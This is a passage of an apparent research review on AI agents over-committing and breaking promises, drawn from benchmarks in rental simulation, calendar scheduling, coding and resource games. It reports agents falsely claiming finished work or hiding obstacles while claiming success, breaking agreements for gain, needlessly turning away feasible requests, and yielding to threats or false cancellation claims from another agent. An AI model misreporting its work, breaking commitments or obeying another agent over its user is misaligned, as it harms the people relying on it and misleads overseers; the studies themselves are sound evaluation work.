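Some of these conflicts arise because the model leaves no time to clean equipment between bookings. Huang and colleagues checked each newly confirmed booking against the shop's calendar twice, once assuming equipment could go out again the day it came back and once allowing a day for cleaning. In its first world, DeepSeek confirmed 415 bookings that lasted beyond the day of confirmation. About 10% did not fit even with no cleaning time, so DeepSeek had promised the same items twice. Another 21% fitted only if cleaning took no time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Luna and Opus, adding the cleaning day reduced the share of bookings that fitted by at most 3.7 percentage points.

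By day 39, DeepSeek had written down the rule and cancelled two bookings because of it. On days 144 and 145, it still planned to send out sleeping pads on the day they came back, and it had to cancel two more bookings.

DeepSeek later made a stranger mistake with a set of chairs. On day 177, it had a confirmed booking for three chairs, with pickup on day 180. On day 178, it correctly counted only one chair that would be ready, because the others were due back on day 180 and would need cleaning. It then took the confirmed booking as evidence that chairs could go out on the day they came back. It saved this rule in its notes and read it again the next morning. The chairs came back on time but were not clean until day 181, so the shop cancelled the booking and paid 16 yuan in compensation.

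The reasoning is circular, since the confirmation existed only because the agent had accepted the booking. It is as if the assistant found 27 hours of work due by Wednesday evening and concluded that the analyst must be able to do it because it had already promised everyone that she would. Printing "confirmed" beside a booking makes this mistake more likely if nothing has checked that the booking can go ahead. However, DeepSeek's instructions warned against it in every session.

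Opus made a more ordinary error. It found the information it needed but used it only for the problem it was working on. On day 124, it checked the cleaning queue and correctly saw that a table and some chairs would be ready for a booking the next day. On day 129, it checked the queue again because of a possible chair shortage on day 133. The same records showed that the sleeping bags and pads for a pickup on day 130 would not be ready until day 131. Opus kept preparing for the chair shortage, and the next day the shop cancelled the booking for the sleeping bags and pads.

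### The lantern

The clearest case of over-commitment involves GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the seven models. Its shop owned one lantern with a long running time.

On day 78, GPT-6.1 Sol accepted a booking that needed the lantern on days 90 to 92. On day 82, another customer asked for the lantern on days 89 to 92. GPT-6.1 Sol looked up the first booking, described the new one as feasible for the shop, and accepted it. It noticed the conflict on day 88, the last day it could propose changes to the first customer, because the shop must propose them at least two days before pickup. The renegotiation failed. The second customer collected the lantern on day 89, and on day 90 the shop cancelled the first customer's booking and paid 40.50 yuan in compensation.

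The agent had just read the record of the first booking, which should have made it refuse the second. It didn't have to forecast anything or add up several bookings, because there was only one lantern and the dates overlapped whether or not it came back on time and however long it took to clean. Even a model that handles most bookings well can therefore find the right promise and still accept a booking that conflicts with it. Huang and colleagues replayed the decision and confirmed that the lantern would have stayed reserved for the first customer if the agent had declined the second booking. They see a misjudgment rather than a deliberate choice to drop the first customer, since nothing in the agent's replies before it accepted suggests that it meant to.

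The six days between the second acceptance and the discovery made cancelling the first booking more expensive. Under the compensation formula, cancelling it would have cost about 10 yuan by day 83 and about 32 by day 88. Declining the second request on day 82 would have required no compensation. The customer who had asked first lost the lantern, mainly because the second trip started a day earlier.

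### When the agent sees the conflict

The same models could handle a conflict sensibly once they had recognised it. On day 184, DeepSeek saw that two bookings due the next day needed one more sleeping bag and one more foam pad than the shop would have. Cancelling either booking, one worth 73.50 yuan in rent and the other 13.20, would solve the problem. DeepSeek compared the rents, the compensation and how long each booking would tie up the equipment. It cancelled the cheaper booking that day, at a cost of 7.86 yuan, and the other customer received everything. Waiting until pickup would have cost 8.80 yuan and might have left the equipment with the customer who had the cheaper booking.

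Opus found a conflict much earlier, on day 183, when it noticed that a tent it had promised for day 189 was also needed for another booking. The customer had already refused to change the date. A second tent would have cost 89.61 yuan and would probably have arrived in time, but the booking was worth only 29 yuan. Opus considered what else the new tent might earn and what it would resell for, and decided not to buy it. It cancelled the booking six days ahead, at a cost of 5.18 yuan, which left the customer time to find another tent.

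These decisions suggest that agents have more trouble finding a conflict than deciding what to do about it. DeepSeek, which made the mistake with the chairs, chose between the two bookings without help. But two cases are too few to show how often agents decide this well, and both customers still lost something the shop had promised them. The agents also chose what was best for the shop. By that standard, the assistant would break its promise to whichever colleague mattered least to the company.

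Some agents may also have over-committed on purpose, because cancelling early costs little. With a week's notice, the shop can cancel a booking for a quarter of the first day's rent, and the simulation adds no further penalty for a bad reputation. An agent might reasonably accept a doubtful booking, wait to see whether the equipment turned up, and cancel if it didn't, much as an airline sells more seats than it has. Some of the shortages in the table could come from such gambles. If so, most of the gambles turned out badly. The four models with the most shortages paid between 803 and 1,578 yuan in compensation on average, against 229 to 473 for the other three. DeepSeek's compensation payments were more than twice its overall loss.

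### Models against a fixed set of rules

Calendar, a set of rules described by Huang and colleagues, uses no language model. Each day, it rebuilds a schedule from records the agents can also see. It accepts a booking if the rent is expected to exceed the cost of cleaning and the booking creates no shortage, allowing a day for cleaning. It handles only twelve products, at fixed prices.

GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat Calendar in both worlds. Luna and MiMo beat it in one world and fell well short in the other, and the other four models did worse than Calendar in both. Opus and DeepSeek each delivered nearly twice as many bookings as Calendar but ended with less money.

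Calendar's acceptance check is only one of several differences that may explain this result. Calendar also took on fewer reservations and earned more than half of its rent from walk-in customers. It collected less total rent than the four models it beat in both worlds, but it finished ahead because its costs were lower by an even larger amount. Opus fell behind partly because its prices were low. It charged less than GPT-6.1 Sol in 75 of 77 pairs of matching bookings, and its total rent on the matching bookings was 30–37% lower. The final value of the business is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent kept its promises.

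Calendar's delivery rate is more informative. It never accepted a booking that it projected to cause a shortage, yet it still failed to deliver 11 bookings in one world and 17 in the other, about 8% of the total. Late returns, damage and a crowded cleaning queue can all spoil a plan that was sound when the shop accepted the booking. Opus's failure rate of about 9% is close to Calendar's, so over-commitment should not be blamed for all of its failures. GLM's failure rate was 27%, three times Opus's.

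Caution also loses revenue. To protect a booking for day 146, Luna closed a sleeping pad to walk-in customers from day 134. Huang and colleagues found that on day 135 the shop could have rented it to someone who would return it on day 139, a week before the pickup, for a gain of nearly 10 yuan. They tested 40 dates in each world. On about 31% of them, raising one of Luna's limits slightly would have earned money without endangering a booking. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 12.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol kept more of its promises than Luna and also turned away less business that it could have served.

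### How far the results carry over

Each model ran the shop only once in each world, and some models' results differed considerably between the two. DeepSeek delivered 75% of its bookings in one world and 84% in the other, and Luna's gain in the second world was about half its gain in the first. The division of the models into two groups is more reliable than their order within each group.

The customers follow fixed rules, accepting or refusing an offer according to price, equipment and dates. They never plead or insist, so a model that gives in under pressure would show no sign of it here. YC-Bench's clients don't talk at all. Both benchmarks also reward the agent for making money rather than for keeping its word, so it may treat a broken promise as another expense.

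Rental dates also differ from work deadlines because a double booking usually doesn't affect other customers. The cleaning queue is an exception. The shop can clean only a limited amount each morning, so a few muddy tents may delay the chairs another customer is waiting for. YC-Bench is closer to the analyst's week, but its results don't show how many tasks were late because the agent had accepted an extra one.

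In both simulations, a single agent makes every promise and can look them all up in one set of records. But the assistant that answers Dana may have made its promises to Ana, Ben and Chen in conversations it can no longer access.

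## Promises made in separate conversations, and people who rely on them

An assistant can promise the same hours to two people without contradicting itself, because it may make each promise in a different session. Ana's session contains her request and a promise for Tuesday evening, and Dana's contains her request and a promise for Wednesday evening. A manager who read all four transcripts one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, because no single session shows that the promises add up to 27 hours of work due within 24.

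### Why a shared calendar may not be enough

In all four sessions, the assistant promises the same analyst's time. If it enters each accepted task in the analyst's calendar, it can find the other tasks there during Dana's session without seeing the other conversations. This works only if it records each promise before it checks the calendar in the next session.

Suppose the calendar already holds Ana's 12 hours and Chen's 6 when Ben and Dana write at the same moment. Both sessions read the calendar and find 12 free hours before Wednesday evening. Ben needs 10 hours and Dana needs 5, so each request fits on its own, and both sessions accept, committing the agent to 15 hours of work in the 12 available.

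Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two processes. Both sessions ran a proper acceptance check, and the agent still over-committed. To prevent this, the system has to make Dana's session wait until the agent has either recorded its promise to Ben or turned him down.

A session can also mislead the others by promising work before it books the time. If the assistant agrees to do work for Ben but waits for his data before booking the hours, those hours look free to every other session until the data arrives.

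### Scheduling meetings for a professor

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared isolated and shared sessions on a simple task, scheduling 30-minute meetings with a fictional Professor Alvarez. Each person had an agent that could read their calendar, and the agents messaged each other without human help.

In one scenario, students each ask for their own meeting with the professor, who has also set aside time for grant writing and paper revisions. In the other, the professor wants a single meeting with a group of teaching assistants, whose courses leave few times that suit everyone. Each scenario had one, three, five or seven students or teaching assistants. A single agent with all the information could have solved either problem.

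The researchers ran each condition ten times. A run succeeded only if the agents agreed on the meeting times and kept every earlier commitment on their calendars. In one configuration, every agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the other, one agent, usually the professor's, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often they arranged the group meeting.

| Configuration | How the agents communicated | 1 teaching assistant | 3 | 5 |
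|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPT-5.4 | A separate session for each person | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| All GPT-5.4 | One session shared across people | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| All GPT-5.4 | Group chat | not tested | 90% | 60% |
| With Opus 4.8 | A separate session for each person | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| With Opus 4.8 | One session shared across people | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| With Opus 4.8 | Group chat | not tested | 90% | 80% |

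With seven teaching assistants, sharing the session raised success from 0% to 90% in the Opus configuration. With only ten runs, a difference of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be.

Opus was more likely to begin by asking everyone when they were free. That is a sensible way to find a common time, but the sessions were separate, so the agent could not see one person's answer while replying to another. In some runs, the agents kept exchanging messages without agreeing on a time. In others, teaching assistants received different times for the same meeting. Those split bookings closely resemble the analyst's problem, since each conversation ended in a reasonable agreement and the conflict appeared only when somebody compared them.

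GPT-5.4 was more likely to propose a time first, which probably explains why separate sessions harmed it less. If the first proposal suited everyone, the agent never had to combine their answers. If somebody couldn't come, the agents often failed to settle on another time.

A group chat showed all the agents the same messages in the same order and greatly reduced how many they sent. But a newer message could still arrive while an agent was writing its reply. In one example, Alice proposes Tuesday and Cara asks for Wednesday instead. Alice switches to Wednesday just as Cara changes her mind. The case of Ben and Dana involved the same kind of timing fault, but between sessions of one agent.

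### Turning away the last student

Sharing sessions helped much less when students wanted individual meetings. With three students, the GPT-5.4 configuration succeeded in 90% of runs with shared sessions and 100% with separate ones, while the Opus configuration succeeded in 80% with shared sessions and 70% with separate ones. With separate sessions, the GPT-5.4 configuration also succeeded in every run with one student, but in only 60% of runs with five. The Opus configuration succeeded in 90% of runs with one student and 60% with five.

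The professor's agent typically gave out times first come, first served and turned later students away. Suppose the professor is free at 10:00 on Tuesday and Wednesday. The first student could come on either day, and the agent books Tuesday. The second can come only on Tuesday, so the agent turns them away, even though moving the first student to Wednesday would have made room for both.

These runs are evidence against the idea that models over-commit because they accept every request. An agent that always agreed would have double-booked the professor. This agent kept its earlier bookings and made the opposite mistake, refusing too much. More context would not be expected to fix that, because the professor's calendar already showed which times the agent had given away. The agent failed to ask an earlier student to move.

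The task may also have made refusing easier. A meeting at 10:00 on Tuesday visibly fills that slot, but the analyst's calendar may not look full when Dana asks for 5 hours by Wednesday. An agent that refuses to double-book a meeting might still accept her request.

The professor's agent was less firm when another agent pressured it. Chugh and colleagues had a student's agent threaten to report the professor for discrimination unless the professor cancelled an earlier commitment and accepted a particular time. The threat worked in 30% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 10% with Opus. The GPT-5.4 agent moved the earlier commitment or booked over it, while the Opus agent cut short the professor's attendance.

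Falsely telling an agent that its existing commitment had been cancelled worked better than threatening it. This succeeded in every GPT-5.4 run and in 20–30% of runs in the Opus configuration. Some agents acted on the claim even after recognising that it was unverified. The difference between the configurations may be exaggerated, because the researchers refined the wording of their attacks against GPT-5.4 and then reused it on the Opus configuration. A person can lose a meeting because of a conversation they took no part in.

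Shared sessions also caused mistakes. In some runs, a student's agent changed an earlier commitment, for example because it confused an existing meeting with the student's advisor with the one with Professor Alvarez. Opus, acting for the professor, often sent students updates about meetings that did not involve them. If the analyst's assistant handled every conversation in one session, it might keep better track of her hours but tell Ben about Dana's work.

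An agent that rearranges bookings also has to judge which booking should take priority. *PEARL* (2026) tests this with conflicts spread over a calendar year, during which the agent has to learn its user's preferences. Qwen-3-30B-Think had an average error rate of 35%.

### When one agent hears everybody

An agent that receives all the messages may still lose track of them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models on 216 meeting-scheduling problems in which one agent receives everybody's messages together. In half of the problems, the participants state their availability at the start, and in the other half they withhold some constraints until the agent asks. The agent succeeds if the final time suits everyone whose attendance is required.

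GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate at 80.1%, with 85.2% on problems with full information and 75.0% on those with hidden constraints. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 69.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.5% and Llama-3-70B 22.9%. Success rates fell as the groups grew from 2 people towards 20.

To find out why the task was hard, Yang and colleagues reran it on four of the models with the same calendars and constraints, but with a single organiser who answered for everybody. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. With full information, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 94.4%. The models could therefore usually find a suitable time when they didn't have to deal with several people. The researchers attribute the difficulty to tracking each person separately. But the organiser answered only from the calendars, so the models may also have had less negotiating to do.

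The rates also depend on the simulated participants, who were played by another language model. Success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them.

An agent can ignore a refusal it has just received, as Llama-3-70B did in one failure. Rupert said that on Wednesday he could meet only at 11:00 or 14:00 because of system maintenance. The agent announced a meeting for all six participants at 10:30 and told Rupert it had found a time that worked for him. The other participants might plan their day around a meeting that he can't attend.

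### Moving earlier meetings

The professor's agent rarely revisited its earlier bookings, but *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a direct reason to do so. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 time slots. Many slots already contain errands, some of which the agents cannot move. Five meetings then arrive one after another, each involving three of the agents.

The program that creates the calendars first reserves a hidden solution, so the agents can always fit in all five meetings. A solver then finds the way to do it with the lowest total penalty. Moving an earlier meeting adds 1 point for each participant whose calendar changes. Moving an errand adds 1 point in half of the 90 tasks and between 1 and 3 in the rest. Sometimes the best plan is to move an earlier meeting instead of a high-penalty errand, and this may mean contacting somebody who isn't invited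 to the new meeting.

The agents talk first and then change their calendars independently. The new meeting counts as scheduled only if all three participants put it in the same slot and every earlier meeting still appears at the same time on all its participants' calendars. The second condition fails when an agent makes room for the new meeting by moving an old one only on its own calendar. That agent breaks a promise from an earlier conversation to keep the one it just made.

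Zou and colleagues tested seven models in mixed teams, so each model's score depends partly on its teammates. Success rates ranged from 77.0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 93.3% for Qwen 3.6 Plus when all errands cost the same to move, and from 76.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 84.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro when costs varied.

When costs varied, GPT-5.4 Mini's cost per game was also 1.49 points higher than the solver's, while the other models exceeded it by 0.24 to 0.59. These figures leave out failed meetings, so a model's excess cost can be low partly because it scheduled fewer meetings.

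The two experiments count success differently, so the higher rates here don't necessarily mean that these agents did better than the professor's. *CalBench* scores each meeting, while Chugh and colleagues count a run as a failure if even one student goes without. If each of five meetings independently had an 85% chance of success, all five would succeed only 44% of the time.

In both experiments, some schedule would have satisfied everyone, so the failures are not, strictly speaking, over-commitment. They show that agents can lose track of promises, refuse feasible requests, or break agreements even when they could meet every request.

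### How a broken promise reaches other people

A late task can delay the next one in the analyst's queue, and it can also harm people she never agreed to do work for. Suppose Ben needs her analysis on Wednesday evening because he has promised a client a report by 17:00 on Thursday. The report will take him 6 hours, so if he starts at 9:00 on Thursday, he has 2 hours to spare.

Because the assistant accepted Dana's task, Ben gets his analysis at noon on Thursday, 3 hours late. He now has 5 hours that day for 6 hours of work, so the client gets the report at 10:00 on Friday, one working hour late. Ben's 2 spare hours absorb most of the delay, but if the client needed the report for a meeting on Thursday evening, it arrives too late to be useful.

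Ben's promise to his client was reasonable when he made it, because he relied on the date he had been given and allowed enough time for his own work. The client may never have heard of Dana, the analyst or the assistant, and a record of the assistant's own promises would not include the client.

Some people lose more than time because they rely on a promise before the work arrives. Ben might turn down another analyst's offer of help or tell the client what the report will contain. If the assistant then cancels his task, it can't restore the offer or the time he spent preparing.

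In experiments on this kind of reliance, the agents could have kept their promises. The results therefore show how a broken promise affects a partner, but not how often over-commitment is the cause.

### Coding partners who do not follow through

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents related changes to make to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message its partner, but neither could see the other's code. A program then merged the two copies and tested both changes. The researchers had already written a combined solution that passed all the tests, so it was always possible to make both changes.

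Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the 652 tasks. A single agent that made both changes succeeded about twice as often. In a test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. They attributed 32% to commitment, their term for cases where an agent didn't do what it had promised or made a promise its partner couldn't verify. In one case, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 that would run before anything else in a function, and later reported that the work was finished. Its partner relied on that report, but the check was missing from the merged code.

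In the most common type of failure, which made up 42% of the total, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other didn't take that work into account. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. An agent can therefore cause trouble by ignoring a promise that its partner keeps, as well as by relying on a broken one.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training may contribute to the second problem. Developers train models to look for evidence before accepting a claim, but an agent that can't see its partner's code has nothing to check. The 32% figure describes failed attempts. Nobody counted how many promises the agents kept, so it does not show how often they break them.

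Pairs clashed less often when they made specific plans early. If the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of attempts ended with clashing edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Successful pairs also tended to name exact files and lines, and to confirm who would do what. But allowing agents to message each other made no significant difference to overall success. Agents often agreed on where each would edit but never discussed whether their changes would work together.

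"The assistant will handle it" is similarly hard for Ben to rely on. If the assistant tells him which analysis is coming, when it will arrive, and where to follow the analyst's progress, he can at least check on it before his client is waiting.

### Agreements dropped at the moment of action

In *CooperBench*, a broken promise may take hours of work to discover. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies a game in which its effect is immediate. Two agents buy materials from a shared stock to complete private projects, each of which earns points for a particular mixture. Each agent can send up to five messages before they place their orders at the same time. If their combined order for any material exceeds the stock, neither agent earns anything.

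Suppose there are 10 units of stone and the agents agree to take 6 and 4. If the first then orders 8, both earn nothing, even though the second ordered exactly what it had promised.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each. The agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% when their goals conflicted most and 6.9% when both could get everything they wanted.

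According to a language model's labels, an agent abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds in which the agents ordered more than the stock. These figures imply that about 38% of the rounds with an abandoned agreement left both agents with nothing. In the rest, the stock still covered both orders. The labels are approximate, because they agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds.

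Some agents seemed to forget their own proposals. After a partner accepted its suggested split, an agent would work out a new order from scratch, never mentioning the agreement in its private reasoning. Others proposed a split and then ordered more when they saw a chance of a higher reward. That looks more like breaking a promise for gain, although Yao and colleagues say further work is needed to distinguish deliberate defection from losing track of the agreement.

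In either case, an agent that settles on a split that does not exceed the stock has made a promise it can keep. The partner also gets no warning of a change of plan, but the game allows no messages once the orders are in, so this is not evidence that an agent would hide the change if it could mention it.

Giving the agents more information barely helped with this problem. In another 120 games, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could see all of each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which they misunderstood each other's situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. The analyst's assistant might likewise know every colleague's deadline and still not assign her time as it had promised.

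The partners were still better off talking. Agents with the most strongly conflicting goals stayed within the stock in 69.5% of rounds when they could exchange messages, but in only 21.8% when they could not. Relying on what a partner says is therefore reasonable in this game, even though the partner sometimes does something else. A player who loses one round can also recover in the next, whereas Ben may not get a second chance with his client. In the game, 83.3% of the rounds after an excessive order earned points.

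### A proposed layer between agents

Chugh and colleagues argue that better models alone will not solve these problems. The software around a model, which they call its harness, mostly manages its work for its own user. They propose a separate "social harness" to manage its dealings with other people's agents. It has five layers:

- Each agent signs its messages, so others can verify who sent them and whom the agent represents.
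- The messaging system can collect answers from a whole group before anyone acts on them, and it can make agents take turns so that their replies don't cross.
- A personal firewall checks messages against the user's rules and the sender's authority. It might stop a student's agent from cancelling somebody else's meeting.
- Shared rules for each task specify, for example, how many people must agree and who may postpone a meeting.
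- Institutions keep records that agents cannot secretly alter, investigate misconduct and can restrict an agent that misbehaves.

Several layers of the proposed design address failures from the experiments. Collecting all the answers first would have helped Opus find a time for the group, and a signed record could prove what a coding agent had promised its partner. But the researchers have not tested the design or measured how much taking turns and checking every message would slow the agents down.

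The design also has no test of whether an agent can keep all its promises, although an operator could add one as a firewall rule. Taking turns within a conversation would not prevent the conflict between Ben and Dana, because they are in different conversations. Their sessions would also have to take turns reading and updating the analyst's calendar.

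## Why nobody is told before the deadline

Ben can warn his client or ask for a smaller analysis only if he knows his date is in danger. The silent period runs from the moment a set of promises can no longer all be kept to the moment somebody tells a creditor. In the analyst's week, it begins on Monday morning, when the assistant accepts Dana's request. If the assistant tells nobody, it ends with the first missed deadline. If the analyst does Dana's task first, Ana finds out on Tuesday evening. If the analyst works in deadline order, Dana finds out on Wednesday evening, and Chen, whose charts will also be late, may not find out until Thursday evening.

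The options for rescheduling the week's work run out long before the deadlines arrive. Suppose the analyst works in deadline order. If Ben agrees by noon on Wednesday to wait until 10:00 on Friday, she can put aside the last 3 hours of his task, finish Dana's exactly on time, and then do Chen's task and the rest of Ben's. At 13:00, she has only 4 hours left for Dana's 5-hour task, so she can no longer meet Dana's deadline even if Ben agrees to wait.

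If the analyst starts with Dana's task, there is much less time to act. Ana's analysis takes 12 hours, so the analyst must begin it by 13:00 on Monday to deliver it on Tuesday evening. If the work hasn't begun by then, reordering the tasks can't prevent the analysis from being late, but Ana may see no sign of trouble for another 12 working hours.

An assistant may stay silent because it never worked out that its promises conflict, because it has lost track of a promise, or because nothing prompts it to run again. It may also notice the conflict and not mention it, or wrongly report that all is well. Researchers have studied lost promises and wrong reports far more than the other causes.

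### A conflict nobody has worked out

An assistant that hasn't added up the hours it has promised can't warn anyone that they conflict. If Ben asks on Monday afternoon whether his analysis is on track, the assistant may honestly say yes. GPT-6.1 Sol was in a similar position for the six days before it noticed that it had promised its shop's only long-running lantern twice. Training a model to be more candid would not make it warn people sooner in such cases, because it has to find the conflict first.

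Sometimes nobody could have found the conflict at the start. Suppose the assistant declined Dana's request, but Ana's task takes 15 hours instead of the estimated 12. The promise to Ben was then impossible to keep from Monday morning, but the first clear sign comes at 13:00 on Tuesday, when Ana's analysis should be finished and isn't. A long silent period is therefore not always the assistant's fault. But an assistant that checks the analyst's workload only when a new request arrives will miss Tuesday's sign and lose the chance to give Ben 12 working hours' notice.

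### Promises that drop out of view

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to remember to do something later. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a test of this ability for LLM agents. The test, Virtual Week, resembles a board game, and psychologists use it to study the effects of ageing and illness.

In the adapted version, an agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step, it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday activities to proceed. It must also select any tasks due at that moment from a menu that mixes its open tasks with distractors.

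A task may become due at a certain time, when something happens in the scene, or when news arrives in one of 11 channels. These include the clock, email and an appointment portal, and the agent must check them to see what is in them. The agent also has to carry seven tasks over to a later day and follow 11 updates that cancel, replace or reschedule earlier tasks.

The score penalises both missed tasks and wrong selections. TP is the number of due tasks the agent selected, FP the number of selections that were not due, and FN the number of due tasks it left out:

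F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If three tasks are due and the agent selects two of them and nothing else, it scores 4/5, or 80%. If it selects one of them and one distractor, it scores 2/5, or 40%. An agent therefore can't score well by selecting everything or nothing.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4, in eight configurations. The table shows averages across the models for six of the configurations. The last column instead gives totals over all eight runs.

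| Configuration | F1 | Tasks from an earlier day done on time | Updated tasks done on time | Wrong selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 |
| Single agent with a to-do list | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 |
| Nudges the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 |
| Nudges every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 32.1% | 44.4% | 422 |
| Nudges every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 |
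| A coordinator with three helpers | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 273 |

The nudges suggest channels to check but don't reveal what is in them. The other two configurations replaced the coordinator's decisions with a vote among the helpers and scored 37.2% and 35.3%.

The best average across models was 65.1%, but GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% in the same configuration. Each model went through the week only once per configuration, so small differences mean little. The optional nudges beat the to-do list on average only because of Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% as a plain single agent to 71.9% with the nudges. Without that model, the to-do list would average 65.0% and the optional nudges 64.1%.

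The agents did worst on tasks that required checking another channel for updates. With optional nudges, they completed 10.0% of these tasks, compared with 54.7% of those that required checking the clock. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked at the channel where the library had posted an update. The analyst's assistant could miss her lack of progress in the same way if she records it in a ticket system that the assistant doesn't open.

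Changed dates also caused problems. In one run, an update moved a task to 11:00, the same time Qwen3-32B had to take a routine dose of medication. It checked the clock, took the medication and left out the other task. If Ben agrees to wait until Friday, the assistant has to remember the new date as well as the old promise.

A missed task in PM-Bench differs somewhat from the analyst's problem, because nobody is waiting for a warning and the agent could have done every task on time. The menu also keeps the descriptions of open tasks visible to the agent. An assistant that starts a new session without its notes has no such menu, so it might lose track of more promises than these scores suggest.

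### Reminders that nobody asked for

To warn Ben, the assistant has to raise a subject he hasn't mentioned. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 1,265 tasks. In one example, a taxi passenger mentions early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk, then talks about other things before writing "I've arrived." The model should remind the passenger about the cello without being asked.

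The last part of these conversations differs between versions. In some, the user's final message also contains an unrelated request. In others, the danger has already passed, and the model should give no reminder. The table shows how often three of the models responded correctly, including GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning before it answered.

| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, with another request | No reminder needed |
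|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

When GPT-5.2 reasoned at length, it rarely missed a danger, but it gave a needless reminder in more than half of the cases where the danger had passed. Similarly, the fixed nudges in PM-Bench helped agents notice more of the news in hidden channels but also more than doubled their wrong selections. An assistant that warned Ben every week would warn him in the week when it mattered, but he might have stopped reading the warnings by then.

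The other request is harder for the older models and is also the normal situation in an office. Dana writes because she wants an analysis, and the assistant has to handle her request and notice, in the same turn, how it affects Ben.

Models could usually recall the early fact when asked. The strongest ones correctly answered about 98% of direct questions, such as where the cello was, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Unprompted reminders became less reliable as conversations grew. At 40,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 gave only 51.2% of the needed reminders, down from 73.4%, and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave 92.6%, down from 98.2%. Both comparisons exclude the cases with another request. The assistant might therefore correctly tell a manager when Ben's analysis is due, but still fail to consider that deadline when Dana writes.

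Searching old messages lowered GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 60.0% to 51.6%, because the final message often shared no words with the fact that mattered. A memory system that always kept the most important facts in the prompt raised accuracy slightly, from 60.0% to 62.3%.

Zhang and colleagues tested reminders about the user's own belongings, plans and rules, such as reminding a passenger about a cello. A model that gives these reminders reliably may still not warn Ben that his analysis may be late, because the warning, unlike the reminders, means admitting that the assistant promised too much.

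### When nothing restarts the agent

Both benchmarks call the model each time it has a chance to act, so they don't test what happens when nothing calls it. Suppose Dana's message on Monday morning is the last one the assistant receives before Wednesday. Its reply to her is then its only opportunity to warn anybody. Accepting her request creates the conflict, so the assistant is running at the right moment, but Ben is not in that conversation. To warn him, the assistant needs a tool that can message him and permission to use it.

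An overrun is harder to report because no message arrives to prompt the assistant when it happens. Without a scheduler, the assistant isn't running at 13:00 on Tuesday, when Ana's analysis is still unfinished, so it would be silent whether it was candid or deceptive.

Evidence from assistants in everyday use is thin. M-CARE's *Deferral Decay* (2026), a self-published case report, describes an agent called Hazel_OC that worked with one person, Ricky. By the agent's own count, it put off 147 tasks over 30 days with phrases such as "I will" or "later". It completed 52 of them within a day and 35 after that, and never completed the other 60. Ricky had to remind it about 23 of the 35 late ones, and he asked about only 11 of the 60 it abandoned.

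In 19 of the 60 cases, newer tasks had pushed the old one aside, much as Dana's request does to the analyst's week. In another 23, the task had become pointless, for example because somebody had already fixed the fault, so Ricky may not have missed it. But the agent rarely cancelled such tasks explicitly. Of the 89 to-do notes in its files, it had marked 3 as cancelled and left 55 unresolved.

A second count in the same report covers 142 promises. The agent kept 94% of those it could finish in the same session and 31% of those it could not. These figures are anecdotal and describe only one agent. M-CARE offers no independent check of them, doesn't explain why the two totals differ, and blames the agent's training without testing that explanation. If the counts are roughly right, though, the silence can last past the deadline because the person waiting has also forgotten the promise.

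### Seeing the problem and not mentioning it

The assistant may work out that the week is too full and still not tell Ben. Some experiments suggest that models can behave this way. Lee and colleagues' models often mentioned the conflict between their two roles only when asked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks with broken tools or missing files and found that the agents would hide the obstacle and claim success.

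None of the studies reported here directly tests whether an agent volunteers that one of its deadlines is at risk. The simulated businesses come close, but in YC-Bench the agent cannot warn a client. In OutfitterBench, cancelling early is cheaper, so an agent that cancels promptly may be trying to save money rather than to be open with the customer. An agent that cancels late may not have noticed the conflict.

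Rates from other kinds of test can't fill this gap. An agent that hides a missing file might readily tell Ben about a delay, since a busy week is an easy excuse, or it might be more reluctant to admit the delay than the missing file, because Ben can hold it to a date.

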